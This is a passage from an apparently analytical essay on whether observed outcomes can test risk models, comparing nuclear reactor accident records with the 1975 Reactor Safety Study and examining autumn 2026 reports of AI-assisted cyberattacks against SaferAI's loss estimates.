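Ten quiet years are therefore still consistent with a yearly probability as high as about 26%. The true probability could be far lower, but the record is little evidence of how much lower, because ten quiet years are only 1.5 times as likely if the yearly probability is 1% as they are if it is 5%.

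The calculation also assumes that every year carries the same risk. If AI began to help would-be attackers only two years ago, only those two years are evidence about the risk with AI, and the limit is 78%. Risk models that give yearly probabilities of 2% and 50% are both compatible with this record.

### When reactor accidents tested a risk model

Nuclear power is a case where the outcomes did occur. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each and combining those probabilities. The study estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation.

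In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for a total of perhaps 500 years, so the study's figure implied only a 2.5% chance of any meltdown by that date. If the true rate were ten times higher, a single meltdown would have been about eight times as likely. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it is not conclusive.

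More accidents followed, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By then, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years, and the study's rate implied about 0.7 meltdowns. How badly the study did depends on how we count:

| What counts | Number | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| Every melted core | 5 | 0.1% |
| Every accident | 3 | 4% |
| Every accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 16% |

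A single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting them as independent events judges the study's estimate too harshly. Chernobyl's reactor was very different from the American designs in the study, which is a reason to leave it out. The study's estimated meltdown rate was probably too low, but 36 years of outcomes weren't enough to determine by how much.

The study did better at identifying causes. It had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a valve that stuck open and operators who misread what was happening. A risk model can therefore help find weak points even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. At Fukushima, flooding disabled backup equipment for several reactors at once, which showed the danger of a shared cause. An AI system that helps with many steps of an attack could also act as a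 shared cause, but Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent.

### Whether the attacks of autumn 2026 can test the models

Cyberattacks are common, so modelers of cyber risk need not wait decades for data. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly found vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since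 September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These statements may describe different things. If attackers replace older tools with AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total stays the same. More definite figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in November. In the spring, it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the October rate was about eight times as high.

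The eightfold rise in reports could reflect attackers trying more often, attackers succeeding more often, or victims noticing or reporting more of the breaches. As with the incident counts in the first section, the total can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that AI made attacks eight times as frequent. AI may have been involved in many of the Japanese breaches, but incident records often don't show whether it was.

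SaferAI's estimates also describe a world in which every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. If only some do, and the two groups were otherwise similar, then

observed rise = 1 + share using AI × (rise with full use − 1)

Losses would double whether every attacker used AI that doubled the damage or only a fifth used AI that multiplied it by six. Murray and colleagues argue that yearly figures showing no effect would be significant evidence against a model that predicted a tenfold increase in damage, but this is right only if attackers had adopted the AI systems in question. The modeller would also have to work out which benchmark level matched the AI that attackers were using in autumn 2026, since the NCSC says they are using cheap open models and illegally resold access.

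The NCSC says that AI has made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale, but that the weaknesses they exploit aren't new. This suggests that AI mainly increased the number of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Murray and colleagues' results, where attempts per attacker were never the largest cause of a change in risk. However, lower costs may also have drawn in more attackers, which the models count separately.

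Comparing kinds of attack would test the models better than counting all attacks. With the AI of October 2025, SaferAI's models gave the largest increase in losses for amateur phishing and a decrease for ransomware against large companies. A change in the reporting rules would probably raise the figures for both, whereas the models imply a shift towards phishing. Companies such as Google and Microsoft, which see many failed attacks as well as successful ones, could also check individual steps. SaferAI has predicted that each attacker will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt files once AI can do all of BountyBench's tasks. For future data to test this prediction properly, SaferAI would need to publish how large an increase it expects and how widely it expects attackers to use such AI.
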